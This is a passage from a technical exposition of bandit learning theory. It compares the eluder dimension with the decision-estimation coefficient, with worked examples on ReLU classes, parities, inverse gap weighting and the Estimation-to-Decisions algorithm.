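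For the sigmoid, the localised dimension is provably at most of order d log(1 + S²/ε) whenever σ is at most 1/(12eˢ), which is about 0.0006 at S = 5. The dimension that multiplies √T therefore no longer contains the exponential factor.

The factor eˢ, which is 148 at S = 5 and about 22,000 at S = 10, reappears in Γ′ because the proof separately counts the rounds in which the learner's chosen function is still far from the truth. Those rounds add a term proportional to eˢ times powers of d and S and logarithms of T. For large T, this term is a small part of the total. The localisation happens only in the proof, so the learner runs an ordinary optimistic algorithm with confidence sets based on log-loss. An earlier method for logistic bandits got a similar result by adding a separate warm-up phase.

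### Kernel classes and information gain

The linear bound is useless when the number of features is infinite, as it is for many kernel methods. A kernel K(a, a′) measures the similarity of two actions as the inner product of their feature vectors, without computing the features. The class F consists of linear functions of those features with weight vectors of length at most S. The eluder dimension of F depends on how many features matter at a given precision.

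Information gain measures this. For actions a₁, …, aₖ it is

γ = log det(I + M/λ),

where M is the k × k matrix of similarities K(aᵢ, aⱼ) and λ sets the noise level. Up to a constant factor, it is the amount that k noisy observations teach a learner about a reward function drawn from a Gaussian prior. If every action has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to the rest, each observation adds log(1 + 1/λ), and the gain grows linearly in k. If all k actions are identical, the gain is only log(1 + k/λ).

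*A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension* (Huang, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) shows that the eluder dimension is below the critical information gain, the point at which new actions stop adding a constant amount of information each. Formally, the critical information gain is the smallest k for which no choice of k actions has a gain above ck, for a fixed constant c. The result uses λ = (ε/2S)² and c = log(3/2).

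By the same determinant argument as in the linear case, each ε-independent action adds more than log(3/2) to the gain. Conversely, any action that adds more than log 2 must be ε-independent of the earlier ones. We can reorder any set of actions so that their contributions decrease, and those that add more than log 2 then come first and form an eluder sequence. This gives a matching lower bound on the eluder dimension, up to constants and a factor of order log(1/ε).

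The size of the dimension depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay. Fast decay means that the functions in F are smooth and that a few features account for most of their variation. Suppose that actions are points in p dimensions and that the i-th eigenvalue is at most of order i^(−q), for q above 2 + 1/p. From the estimates that Huang and colleagues quote, the eluder dimension is then at most of order

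(1/ε)^(2(q+p)/(q(q−1))), up to logarithms.

With p = 10 and q = 20, the eluder dimension at precision 1/T grows like T^0.16 and the log covering number grows like T^0.11, so the regret bound is about T^0.63. With p = 200 and the same q, the bound on the eluder dimension grows faster than T, so the regret bound is useless. For the regret bound to stay useful, the functions have to be smoother as the number of input dimensions increases.

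The two measures nearly coincide, but regret bounds based on them can differ a lot. In the same paper, Huang and colleagues compare two published bounds for reinforcement learning with kernels. For p = 10 and q = 20, the bound based on information gain grows like T^0.87, while the bound based on the eluder dimension grows like T^1.66. The second is worse than the trivial bound because its proof evaluates the eluder dimension at a precision of about T⁻⁵.

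Huang and colleagues conjecture that if F is a convex subset of a vector space with non-empty interior, the eluder dimension gives sublinear regret only when the information gain is also sublinear. For this large family of classes, the eluder dimension would then give sublinear regret for little beyond kernel classes. They also note that both measures essentially count the dimensions of the surrounding space and miss other structure, such as sparsity.

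*Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2021) shows that the eluder dimension of linear rewards is still of order d when only a few of the d weights are nonzero. Suppose exactly one weight is nonzero, and it equals 1. If each action uses a single feature, the rewards form the indicator class. But if actions can mix features and there is no noise, the learner can play an action that uses half of the features and see whether the reward is zero. Repeated halving finds the nonzero weight among a million in about 20 plays.

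### Parities

Linear, logistic and polynomial rewards are generalised linear models, and kernel classes extend the linear case to infinitely many features. If only these classes had a small eluder dimension, the general theorem would add little to older results about them.

To test this, Li and colleagues define a generalised rank. The σ-rank of F is the smallest dimension d in which we can write every function in F as f(a) = σ(⟨w(f), φ(a)⟩), where all the functions share one feature map φ and the vectors w(f) and φ(a) have bounded length. For the identity σ(z) = z, this is the ordinary rank. Minimising the σ-rank over all non-decreasing σ with slope at most 1 gives the smallest dimension in which we can represent F as a monotone generalised linear model.

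Their counterexample is the class of parities. An action is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and each reward function is the product of the bits in a fixed subset of positions. With three bits, for example, one of the eight functions is x₁x₃. Flipping a bit changes the sign of the reward only if that bit is in the subset.

If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, multiplying bits becomes adding them modulo 2, and each parity becomes a linear function modulo 2. Two parities that agree on some strings therefore also agree on every sum of those strings modulo 2. So each string in an eluder sequence must be linearly independent of the earlier ones modulo 2. At most d strings can be independent, so the eluder dimension is at most d.

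The generalised rank of the same class is at least 2^(d/2) − 1 for every monotone σ. With d = 100 bits, the eluder dimension is at most 100, but any monotone generalised linear model needs about 10¹⁵ dimensions, so the slope-ratio formula cannot give a useful bound for any choice of features.

Parities separate the two measures well, but without contexts they give a trivial bandit problem. The string of all +1s has reward +1 under every parity, so a learner that always plays it has no regret. The learner needs to identify the parity only in a contextual version, where the context fixes some of the bits and the learner chooses the rest.

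For functions with two values, Li and colleagues prove a stronger separation. For every N there is a class on N actions whose eluder dimension relative to one fixed function is 4, while its sign rank, the version of generalised rank for two-valued functions, is at least of order N^(1/9)/log N. They use a counting argument to show that such a class exists, but do not construct one. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, takes the separation to mean that guarantees based on the eluder dimension extend far beyond linear and generalised linear models. However, parities and randomly generated classes are not good evidence that any of the additional classes resemble rewards that people want to learn.

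### Why a single ReLU is enough to make the dimension explode

The eluder dimension can also be exponentially larger than the generalised rank. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(z, 0), a standard component of neural networks. The class of rewards max(⟨θ, x⟩ + b, 0), where x is a vector of d numbers, has ReLU-rank at most d + 1, because we can treat b as the weight on a constant feature. But the slope of a ReLU is zero for negative z, so r is infinite and the slope-ratio bound is vacuous.

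To see what goes wrong, take a unit vector u and the reward

f(x) = max(⟨u, x⟩ − (1 − ε), 0)

for x on the unit sphere. The reward is zero except on a small cap around u, and it rises to ε at u itself. For ε = 0.1 in three dimensions, the cap covers 5% of the sphere. In 100 dimensions it covers less than one part in 10³⁵. A learner that plays outside the cap sees a reward of zero and gets no hint of the direction in which the cap lies.

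We can choose many such caps so that no cap contains another's centre. At each centre, the reward is ε under that cap's function and zero under all the others, so on these centres the ReLU class contains the indicator class, scaled by ε. Li and colleagues use a sphere-packing argument to show that at least (1/(2ε))^(d/2) centres fit on the sphere. For ε = 0.1, this is about 10 million in 20 dimensions and about 9 × 10³⁴ in 100 dimensions.

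Multiplying θ and b by 10 raises a peak of height 0.1 to 1 without moving or widening the cap. If the weights and bias together have length at most R, the eluder dimension is at least (R/(4ε))^(d/2).

Dong and colleagues independently prove a similar lower bound on the eluder dimension, of order ε^(−(d−1)). They also show that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−(d−2)) plays to find a nearly best action, even without noise. So a better algorithm or proof could not remove the exponential worst-case dependence on d.

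Replacing the flat part of the ReLU with a gentle slope helps only in the simplest networks. A leaky ReLU has slope 1 for positive z and a small positive slope, say 0.01, for negative z. The slope-ratio bound therefore applies to a single unit, with r² = 10,000. But in a two-layer network, a weighted sum of leaky units at z and −z can cancel the small slope and reproduce an ordinary ReLU exactly, so the exponential lower bound still applies.

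### Star number and threshold dimension

In the ReLU example, the order of the actions makes no difference. Every cap is invisible from all the other centres, those that come later as well as those that come earlier. The star number captures this stronger kind of independence. Fix a function f⋆ in F. The star number at precision ε is the largest m for which there are actions a₁, …, aₘ and functions f₁, …, fₘ in F such that, for every i,

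|fᵢ(aᵢ) − f⋆(aᵢ)| > ε and Σ (fᵢ(aⱼ) − f⋆(aⱼ))² ≤ ε², summed over all j ≠ i.

Like the eluder dimension, the star number is the largest value over all tolerances of at least ε and all choices of f⋆. Summing only over j < i in the same formula gives the version of the eluder dimension that Li and colleagues use. This version is never larger than the original, because one of the two functions in each comparison must be f⋆. The star number is never larger than either version, because it imposes more constraints.

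The star number can be much smaller than the eluder dimension. Let the actions be the numbers 1 to n, and let each reward function be 0 below some cutoff and 1 from the cutoff onwards, with one more function that is 0 everywhere. The eluder dimension is n, because a learner who tries 1, 2, 3 and so on and always sees 0 still can't tell what the next reward will be. But a 0 at one action implies a 0 at every earlier action, and the star number is only 2.

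For functions with two values, Li and colleagues show that indicator-like and cutoff-like patterns are the only ways to get a large eluder dimension. They measure the cutoff pattern by the threshold dimension. This is the largest m for which there are actions a₁, …, aₘ and functions f₁, …, fₘ such that each fᵢ agrees with f⋆ on every action before aᵢ and disagrees with it on aᵢ and every later action. If M is the larger of the star number and the threshold dimension, they prove that

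M ≤ eluder dimension ≤ 4ᴹ.

The upper bound follows from Ramsey's theorem. If we colour the line between every pair of points in a large enough set red or blue, the theorem guarantees a large group of points joined by lines of only one colour. In an eluder sequence, fⱼ must agree with f⋆ on aᵢ whenever i < j, but fᵢ may or may not agree with f⋆ on aⱼ. We draw a line between each pair of actions and colour it red if fᵢ agrees with f⋆ on aⱼ and blue if it disagrees. Actions joined only by red lines form a star sequence, and actions joined only by blue lines form a threshold sequence. A long enough eluder sequence therefore contains a long star sequence or a long threshold sequence.

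The eluder dimension of a two-valued class is finite exactly when its star number and threshold dimension are both finite. Both quantities were already known in learning theory. The star number determines how many labels a learner needs when it can choose which examples to have labelled. The threshold dimension is finite exactly when a learner can learn to predict labels one at a time on an arbitrary sequence of inputs.

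The two-sided bound is much less informative as a numerical estimate. If the star number and the threshold dimension are both 10, the eluder dimension could be anywhere between 10 and about a million. This exponential gap is unavoidable in general, because for every N there is a class with eluder dimension N whose star number and threshold dimension are at most a constant times log N.

The result doesn't carry over to real-valued rewards, at least with the natural definition of threshold dimension. Li and colleagues give a class of N functions in which fⱼ is 0 before action j, ε at action j, and 0.99ε afterwards. Its eluder dimension is N, but its star number is 2 and its threshold dimension is 1. The functions resemble thresholds, but their values after action j fall just short of the ε that the definition of threshold dimension requires.

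### Settling for a local maximum

Classes of neural networks contain ReLU-like functions, so a learner that uses such a class may face an exponential eluder dimension even when the true reward is simple. Dong and colleagues show that this can make an optimistic learner fail. In their example, the true reward is linear on the unit sphere and there is no noise, so d plays along the coordinate axes would determine it exactly. But the learner considers all two-layer networks of width d, and some of these equal a linear function plus a narrow bump.

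An optimistic learner plays the action at the top of the highest bump that its data do not exclude. Finding no bump there rules out only a tiny fraction of the possible locations, so it tries another one. It needs exponentially many plays in d, even with the tightest upper bounds that its data allow.

Dong and colleagues respond with a weaker goal, local regret, which compares each play with the worst approximate local maximum instead of the best action. An action is an approximate local maximum if the reward has almost no slope and almost no upward curvature there.

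The paper's algorithm, ViOlin, works without optimism. In each round it fits a distribution over models to the data so far and plays the action with the highest average predicted reward. It then plays a few nearby actions to estimate the slope and curvature of the true reward in random directions, and trains the models to predict these as well. If the previous action was not near a local maximum, the true reward rises in some direction from there. A model with accurate slopes and curvatures predicts the same rise, so maximizing the predicted reward leads to a better action.

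The resulting local regret is at most of order √(T · R)/ε², where R is the sequential Rademacher complexity, which measures how hard it is to predict the rewards, slopes and curvatures one at a time on an arbitrary sequence of inputs. For smooth two-layer networks, R grows like √T, so this bound grows like T^(3/4)/ε². It depends only logarithmically on the number of action dimensions, even though the eluder dimension of these networks can be exponential in that number.

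A guarantee of reaching an approximate local maximum is weak when such points can have low reward. In a smoothed version of the ReLU example, almost the whole sphere is flat with zero reward, and every flat point counts as an approximate local maximum, so the learner can meet the guarantee without ever finding the cap. The guarantee is most useful when every local maximum is also a global one, as with linear and logistic rewards. In that case, Dong and colleagues convert it into a bound on ordinary regret, but for a finite class of linear functions the bound grows as T^(15/16). Ignoring constants and the size of the class, it would take 10¹⁶ rounds to bring the bound on average regret down to 0.1.

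ViOlin also needs noiseless rewards and continuous actions, because it estimates slopes from tiny differences in reward between neighbouring plays. With noise, even finding a local maximum can take many plays. Dong and colleagues consider a class F of d linear rewards, each equal to one coordinate of the action, with actions on the unit sphere and Gaussian noise. Most actions have coordinates of size about 1/√d, so a typical play gives very little information about which coordinate matters. Any algorithm needs on the order of d plays to find an approximate local maximum with probability 3/4, although log|F| is only log d.

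## The decision-estimation coefficient and the algorithm built on it

A large eluder dimension can mean that a reward class is hard to explore, or only that optimism is a poor way to explore it. An optimistic learner never plays an action it knows to be bad, even if that action would reveal a lot. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduced the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), a measure that does not depend on any one rule for choosing actions. The DEC is the value of a one-round game in which the learner picks a distribution over actions and an opponent picks the truth. Solving the game also gives the learner a distribution to play.

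### The game

The simpler version of the DEC looks only at mean rewards. The learner has an estimate f̂ of the reward function, based on the data so far, and chooses a probability distribution p over actions. The opponent sees p, but not the action that the learner will draw from it, and picks any function f in F as the true reward function. Write a_f for the best action under f. The opponent's payoff is

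E[ f(a_f) − f(a) − γ · (f(a) − f̂(a))² ], with a drawn from p.

The difference f(a_f) − f(a) is the learner's regret in this round if f is the true reward function. The squared term is the squared error of the estimate at the action a that the learner plays. It represents information, because a reward far from the prediction shows that the estimate is wrong. The number γ > 0 is the amount of regret the learner will accept for one unit of information.

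The DEC at f̂ is the payoff when both sides play as well as they can:

dec_γ(F, f̂) = min over p, max over f in F, of E[ f(a_f) − f(a) − γ · (f(a) − f̂(a))² ].

The DEC of the class, dec_γ(F), is the largest such value over the estimates that the learner might hold.

The opponent can choose f = f̂. The learner then gains no information and loses reward whenever it plays anything but the best action, which limits how much it should explore. The opponent can also choose a function that matches f̂ at f̂'s best action but has a higher reward at another action. A learner that always played f̂'s best action would then lose reward in every round without detecting the difference, so p must put some probability on actions where such a function would differ from f̂.

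A larger γ increases the opponent's penalty for every disagreement with f̂, so the DEC falls as γ rises, and the regret rate depends on how fast it falls. For the indicator class, the DEC stays close to 1 until γ is comparable to n. When the estimate is zero everywhere, the learner's best strategy is to play all n actions with equal probability, and the value of the game is 1 − (1 + γ)/n.

### Hellinger distance and richer feedback

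The original definition covers everything the learner observes, not only the mean reward. A model M assigns to each action a a probability distribution M(a) over the reward and any other observation that follows. Let ℳ be the class of models that the learner considers possible, f_M(a) the mean reward of action a under M, a_M the best action under M, and M̂ the current estimate of the model. Foster and colleagues define

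dec_γ(ℳ, M̂) = min over p, max over M in ℳ, of E[ f_M(a_M) − f_M(a) − γ · D²(M(a), M̂(a)) ],

where a is again a draw from p. Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q,

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(z) − √Q(z))², summed over all possible outcomes z,

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outcomes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no outcome in common. Roughly 1/D² observations are enough to tell P from Q.

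Suppose an action earns a reward of either 0 or 1. If the probability of earning 1 is 0.5 under one model and 0.6 under the other, D² is about 0.0101, almost the same as the squared difference in means, 0.01. If the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.011, the squared difference in means is 0.0001, and D² is about 0.0054, which is 54 times as large, because a reward of 1 is eleven times as likely under the second model as under the first.

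Foster and colleagues use a contrived bandit to show that the squared-error version can miss useful information in the rewards. One of K arms has a higher mean reward than the rest, and whenever the learner plays it, digits far to the right of the decimal point in the reward encode that arm's number. The digits barely affect the mean, but a learner that reads them can find the best arm by trying each arm once. Its regret is of order K, however long it plays. With K = 100 arms and T = 1,000,000 rounds, that is about 100, while √(KT) is 10,000.

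Other observations work the same way. In a reinforcement learning problem with H steps per episode, a learner that sees only the total reward may need a number of episodes exponential in H. If it also sees the states it passes through, it needs at most a number polynomial in H and the numbers of states and actions. Observations unrelated to the model leave the DEC unchanged, and discarding part of an observation never lowers it.

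For rewards between 0 and 1, the squared Hellinger distance between two reward distributions is at least the squared difference in their means. Any upper bound on the squared-error DEC therefore also holds for the Hellinger version, but with the Hellinger version the learner has to estimate whole distributions, not only means.

### Estimation-to-Decisions, round by round

The algorithm that plays this game is called Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D). In each round t it does the following.

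1. It gives all past actions and rewards to a prediction method, which returns an estimate f̂ₜ.
2. It solves the game at f̂ₜ, which yields a distribution pₜ over actions.
3. It draws aₜ from pₜ, plays it and observes the reward.

The prediction method needs no knowledge of exploration. Its total error is

Est = Σ E[(f̂ₜ(a) − f⋆(a))²], with a drawn from pₜ, summed over t = 1, …, T.

For a finite class F, one suitable method is exponential weights, which gives each function a weight that shrinks exponentially with its squared error on past data and predicts with the weighted average. With probability at least 1 − δ, Est is then at most of order log(|F|/δ), which matches the estimation error in supervised learning. The weighted average may lie outside F, so the maximum in dec_γ(F) is taken over all weighted averages of functions in F. Foster and Rakhlin show that, when F and the action set are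 finite, allowing any other estimate would not make the DEC larger.

The regret bound follows from adding and subtracting the same quantity. The expected loss in round t equals

( loss − γ · squared error of f̂ₜ ) + γ · squared error of f̂ₜ.

The true function f⋆ is one of the functions that the opponent could have chosen, so the bracket is at most dec_γ(F). Summing over rounds gives

Regret(T) ≤ dec_γ(F) · T + γ · Est.

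The proof uses realizability here. The estimate can be badly wrong about actions the learner rarely plays, because the game already allows for every f in F.

It remains to choose γ. If the DEC is D/γ for some constant D, the two terms are equal at γ = √(DT/Est), and the bound becomes

Regret(T) ≤ 2√(D · T · Est).

This bound has the same form as the eluder bound √(dim · log N · T), with D in place of the eluder dimension. If the DEC falls more slowly, like γ^(−ρ) with ρ below 1, the same balancing gives regret of order T^(1/(1+ρ)) when Est stays bounded. The DEC also gives a lower bound on regret, but according to *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023), the estimation term appears only in the upper bound.

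The learner can solve the game approximately. If its distribution keeps the opponent's payoff below a known value, the same regret bound holds with that value in place of the DEC.

The learner can also restrict the opponent to functions that remain plausible given the data, as in the confidence sets of the optimistic algorithm. The optimistic action is then one possible move, and Foster and Rakhlin show that it limits the opponent's payoff to the action's upper confidence bound minus its estimated reward, plus 1/(4γ). Optimism works well when this difference shrinks quickly, but it need not be the best move.

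*Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) argues that E2D chooses its actions using a worst-case bound that may be loose, and that this looseness can affect the learner's actual performance as well as the guarantee.

### Inverse gap weighting for K arms

With K unrelated arms the game has an exact solution. Let the gap of an action be the difference between the highest estimated reward and its own. Inverse gap weighting plays action a with probability

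p(a) = 1 / (λ + 4γ · gap(a)),

where λ is the number between 1 and K that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The action with the highest estimate has gap 0 and probability 1/λ.

For three arms with estimates 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the gaps are 0, 0.2 and 0.3. Solving for λ gives 2.42 at γ = 1, 1.23 at γ = 10 and 1.02 at γ = 100.

| γ | Probability of arm at 0.8 | Arm at 0.6 | Arm at 0.5 | Expected loss if the estimates are right | DEC |
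|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.413 | 0.311 | 0.276 | 0.145 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.816 | 0.108 | 0.076 | 0.044 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

At γ = 1 the learner plays the arms almost equally often. At γ = 100 it plays the leading arm 98% of the time, and it plays the arm at 0.6 more often than the arm at 0.5.

Suppose that γ is 100 and the middle arm's true reward is 1.0 instead of the estimated 0.6, while the other two estimates are right. The learner then loses about 0.2 per round, because it nearly always plays the wrong arm. But it plays the middle arm 1.2% of the time, and the squared error there is 0.16, so the information term is 100 · 0.0123 · 0.16, or about 0.197. The opponent's payoff is the difference, 0.0025, which is below the DEC of 0.005. The learner can therefore lose a lot from an error this large, but only for a few rounds, because the prediction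 method corrects it.

Foster and Rakhlin prove that this distribution is optimal when the opponent may choose any K real numbers as rewards. Fix p and suppose that the opponent wants action b to be the best. Its most damaging choice is to lower every estimate by 1/(2γ) and then raise the reward of b by 1/(2γ · p(b)). The payoff works out to

f̂(b) − E[f̂(a)] + 1/(4γ · p(b)) − 1/(4γ), with a drawn from p.

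When we average this over b with the learner's own probabilities p(b), the first two terms cancel and the third averages to K/(4γ). The average payoff is thus (K − 1)/(4γ) for every p, so no distribution can make the worst case smaller than that. Under inverse gap weighting the payoff is the same for every b, so the worst case equals the average and the DEC is exactly (K − 1)/(4γ).

With this value and exponential weights, E2D has regret of order √(KT log|F|). With a million functions, log|F| is about 13.8. If there are also three arms and a million rounds, and we ignore the constant in the estimation bound, the γ that minimizes the regret bound is about 190. The regret is then at most about 5,300, or 0.005 per round.

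### Full information, linear and Lipschitz classes

The same game gives very different values for other kinds of structure. All entries in the table omit constants, and the Lipschitz regret also omits the estimation cost.

| Setting | DEC | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 1/γ | √(T · Est) |
| K unrelated arms | K/γ | √(KT · Est) |
| Linear rewards with d features | d/γ | √(dT · Est) |
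| Lipschitz rewards in d dimensions | γ^(−1/(d+1)) | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) |

Under full information, the learner can play the action with the highest reward under its estimated model. If another action is better, the model must be wrong about the reward of at least one of the two. The learner sees both rewards whichever action it plays, so the estimation penalty on the opponent counts this error in full. The resulting bound on the coefficient therefore does not depend on the number of actions.

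For linear rewards, the learner needs a few actions that reveal estimation errors at every action. A G-optimal design is a distribution over actions such that, if the estimate is wrong by v at some action, the expected squared error at an action drawn from the design is at least v²/d. When the feature vectors fill the unit ball, playing the d coordinate directions equally often is such a design. With K unrelated arms, uniform play guarantees only v²/K, so d replaces K in the linear case.

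A learner could play its best estimate most of the time and sample from the design otherwise, but Foster and Rakhlin obtain only a T^(2/3) rate for this method, because it keeps playing actions it already knows to be poor. To reach d/γ, they combine the design with inverse gap weighting. They shrink each action's feature vector according to its gap, so that poor actions count for less, and compute the design for the shrunken vectors. They then mix this design equally with the leading action and weight the result by inverse gaps. For a class of linear functions with d free weights, Est is of order d log T, and the regret is again d√T up to logarithms.

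If the reward function is 1-Lipschitz, the rewards of two actions differ by at most the distance between them. The learner can choose about ε^(−d) points in a d-dimensional action space so that every action is within ε of one of them, and use inverse gap weighting on those points. The DEC is then at most about ε + ε^(−d)/γ, which the best choice of ε reduces to about γ^(−1/(d+1)). The resulting regret rate, T^((d+1)/(d+2)), is the best possible. The Lipschitz assumption therefore helps very little when d is large. With d = 100, average regret falls like T^(−1/102), so bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 10¹⁰² rounds.

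### Replacing the worst case with a prior

Bounding the DEC directly requires a single distribution p that does well against every f in F. It is often easier to reverse the order of play. In the Bayesian version of the game, the opponent first announces a prior μ over F, and the learner then chooses p knowing μ. The payoff is the same as before, averaged over f drawn from μ. By the minimax theorem, the two games have the same value when F and the action set are finite, and under broader conditions too. So a strategy that works for every prior gives a bound on the original DEC, although it does not tell the learner which p to play without a prior.

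Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, is one such strategy when it samples from μ. Let f̄ be the average of f under μ, and let V be the expected squared difference between f(a) and f̄(a), where f and a are independent draws. Since the learner's action has the same distribution as the truly best action, the expected regret is the average of f(a_f) − f̄(a_f). For K arms, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this by √(KV). The information term is at least V for any estimate f̂, so the payoff is at most

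√(KV) − γV ≤ K/(4γ).

This is nearly the exact value of (K − 1)/(4γ), and the proof never mentions inverse gap weighting.

The argument works whenever the learner can keep the information ratio small. This ratio is the squared expected regret in a round divided by the information the learner expects to gain in that round. If the ratio is at most Γ, expected regret is at most √(Γ · information), which is at most Γ/(4γ) + γ · information, so the DEC is at most Γ/(4γ). In the calculation above, V measures information and Γ is K. Other analyses measure information by how much an observation reduces uncertainty about which action is best.

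A learner with a reliable prior can have lower regret than the DEC implies, because the DEC corresponds to the least favourable prior. In the indicator class, for example, if the prior puts all its weight on ten actions, the learner has only ten to search, however large n is.

Foster and colleagues also use the Bayesian game to reduce the estimation term, replacing the log of the number of models with the log of the number of actions that could be best. For K arms with arbitrary rewards, the log of the number of models is of order K up to logarithms, so replacing it with log K improves regret from about K√T to √(KT log K). For the 100-token texts considered earlier, log K is about 1,082. This improvement requires the DEC to stay small for the larger class that contains all mixtures of the models. The proof also shows only that a suitable algorithm exists and does not construct one.

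### Contexts, taken one at a time

When the learner sees a prompt x before it acts, E2D solves a separate game for that prompt. Write F(x) for the set of functions that assign rewards to answers once the prompt is fixed at x. The regret bound becomes

Regret(T) ≤ (largest dec_γ(F(x)) over all prompts x) · T + γ · Est,

and it holds for prompts in any order, even if an adversary picks them. Variety among the prompts affects only the estimation term. The exploration term depends on how the rewards of different answers to one prompt relate to each other.

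The eluder dimension treats each pair of prompt and answer as one action, so it does not separate the two in this way. Suppose there are a million prompts with two possible answers each. The cautious answer always earns 1/2, while the risky answer earns 1 on a single unknown prompt and 0 on the rest. The possible reward functions for the risky answer form an indicator class, so the eluder dimension is at least 999,999. An optimistic learner tries the risky answer on every new prompt until it finds the special prompt. But each prompt has only two answers, so the DEC is at most 1/(4γ) for every prompt, and log|F| is about 13.8. Up to constants, E2D's regret over a million rounds is about 3,700, whereas the optimistic learner's is about 500,000 if the special prompt comes last.

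When each prompt has K unrelated answers, contextual E2D is the algorithm SquareCB, which applies inverse gap weighting to the answers' predicted rewards. Each round takes one call to the prediction method and a number of further steps proportional to K. When the prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a version of SquareCB can refit its predictor at intervals that double in length, or about 20 times in a million rounds. Foster and Rakhlin report that SquareCB is part of the open-source library Vowpal Wabbit, and that Uber, Adyen and Expedia have used SquareCB or its weighting rule.

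The contextual bound also covers linear structure among the answers. Suppose the reward is ⟨φ(x, a), g(x)⟩, where φ is a known map to d features and g is an unknown function from prompts to weights, which can be as complicated as a neural network. For any fixed prompt, the reward is linear in the features, so the DEC is of order d/γ and the regret is of order √(dT · Est). A more complicated g increases Est but not the bound on the DEC.

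### Algorithms for very many actions

An algorithm can have a regret bound that does not depend on the number of actions, K, and still have to score all K actions in every round. Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023), develops contextual bandit algorithms whose regret guarantees and computation do not depend on K. Zhu reports strong results on real datasets with millions of actions.

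One group of these algorithms relies on linear structure among the actions. The other needs no such structure, but the learner is measured against a weaker, smoothed benchmark, which has to spread its choices over many actions and so cannot pick the single best one. This makes an otherwise impossible problem manageable, but for text the benchmark may be too easy to match. If good answers make up a tiny fraction of all possible texts, a benchmark that spreads its choices over a much larger fraction will score badly, so a learner could match it and still rarely give good answers.

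With linear structure, the learner is still compared with the best action overall, but it has to search for the action whose features best match the current weights. A computer can index a few million products by their features, but it cannot list 10⁴⁷⁰ texts. A language model could instead generate a few dozen candidate answers, and the learner could apply inverse gap weighting to those. The guarantee would then compare the learner only with the best candidate in each round, not with better texts that the model did not generate.

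## Where the two measures disagree and how tight they are

The eluder dimension is large when rewards can stay unpredictable for a long time. But to have low regret, a learner only has to find a good action, which can be much easier than predicting every reward. So for some classes the eluder dimension is close to the number of actions while the DEC is tiny or even zero.

### Rewards that the learner never needs to predict

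The threshold functions from earlier are the simplest case of disagreement. Each function is either 0 everywhere or 0 below some cutoff and 1 from the cutoff on. Their eluder dimension on the actions 1 to n is n. But action n earns the highest available reward under every function, so a learner that always plays it has zero regret and needs no feedback.

The DEC of this class is zero. If the learner puts all its probability on action n, its regret is zero whichever function the opponent picks, so the opponent's payoff is never positive.

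An optimistic learner's regret on this class depends on how it breaks ties, since every action starts with a highest plausible reward of 1. To remove the ties, suppose that each action k from the cutoff onwards has a reward of 1 − k/(nT) instead of 1, and that there is no noise. Lower-numbered actions now have slightly higher plausible rewards, so the optimistic learner tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches the cutoff. With n = 2²⁰ actions and the cutoff at n, its regret is almost 1 in each of 1,048,575 rounds. A learner that always plays action n has a total regret of less than 1 over all T rounds.

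The eluder dimension depends only on differences between functions, so replacing every reward function f with 1 − f leaves it unchanged, but this can greatly change the regret. For example, applying this replacement to the indicator class gives one unknown action a reward of 0 and all the others a reward of 1. The eluder dimension is still n − 1, but a learner that repeats one action, and switches if it ever gets a reward of 0, has total regret of at most 1.

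The two measures disagree in the same way for concave rewards, a class that people use in practice. A concave function has no separate peaks, so a learner can climb towards the best action from anywhere. Foster and colleagues point out that the eluder dimension and star number of this class are both exponential in the action dimension d, while the DEC is at most of order d⁴/γ up to logarithms. The resulting regret bound is of order d^2.5 · √T.

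The narrow ReLU caps from earlier explain the difference. With a plus sign, the cap is a hidden peak that the learner has to find, but with a minus sign, the function is concave and the cap is a dip in a plateau that the learner only has to avoid. In 100 dimensions, at precision 0.1, the eluder dimension is at least 9 × 10³⁴ for either sign. Its square root, which enters the regret bound, is at least about 3 × 10¹⁷, whereas d^2.5 is 100,000.

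### Actions worth playing only for information

In the examples so far, the learner needs little or no exploration. The measures can also disagree when the learner must explore but an optimistic algorithm tries the wrong actions.

In the indicator class on n = 2²⁰ actions, we number the actions from 0 to n − 1, writing each number with 20 binary digits. We then add 20 revealing actions, one for each digit. Revealing action j gives a reward of 1/2 if the j-th digit of the winning action's number is 1, and 0 otherwise. There is no noise.

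The eluder dimension is still n − 1. The original actions alone give a sequence of that length. No sequence can be longer, because each independent action must separate at least two functions that agreed on all the earlier actions, and this can happen at most n − 1 times with n functions.

The optimistic learner never plays a revealing action, because until it finds the winner, some untried original action could still give a reward of 1, while no revealing action can give more than 1/2. If the winner is equally likely to be any of the n original actions, the learner fails 524,287.5 times on average, the same as it would without the revealing actions. Thompson sampling has the same problem, because the best action under any function it draws is one of the original actions.

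A learner that starts with the 20 revealing actions learns the winner's number from them and plays the winner from then on. It loses 1/2 or 1 in each of those 20 rounds, for an average total of 15. The optimistic learner loses about 35,000 times as much.

To bound the DEC for any estimate f̂, we round its prediction for each revealing action to 0 or 1/2. The rounded values encode the number of one original action. Any function with a different best action differs from f̂ by at least 1/4 on some revealing action. The learner plays the encoded action with probability 1 − q and divides the remaining q equally among the revealing actions.

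- If the spelled-out action is the winner, the learner loses at most q.
- If another action is the winner, the learner loses at most 1, but the opponent pays a penalty of at least γ · (q/20) · (1/16).

With q = 320/γ, the penalty is at least 1, so the opponent's payoff is at most 320/γ in either case. At γ = 10,000 this bound is 0.032, whereas the DEC of the indicator class without the revealing actions is at least 0.99. For general n, the same argument gives a bound of 16 · log₂(n)/γ.

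With this strategy, E2D has regret of at most 320T/γ + γ · Est, where Est is of order log n and log n is about 13.9. If we ignore the constants in Est and choose the best γ, this bound is about 133,000 over a million rounds, while optimism has regret of about half a million on average.

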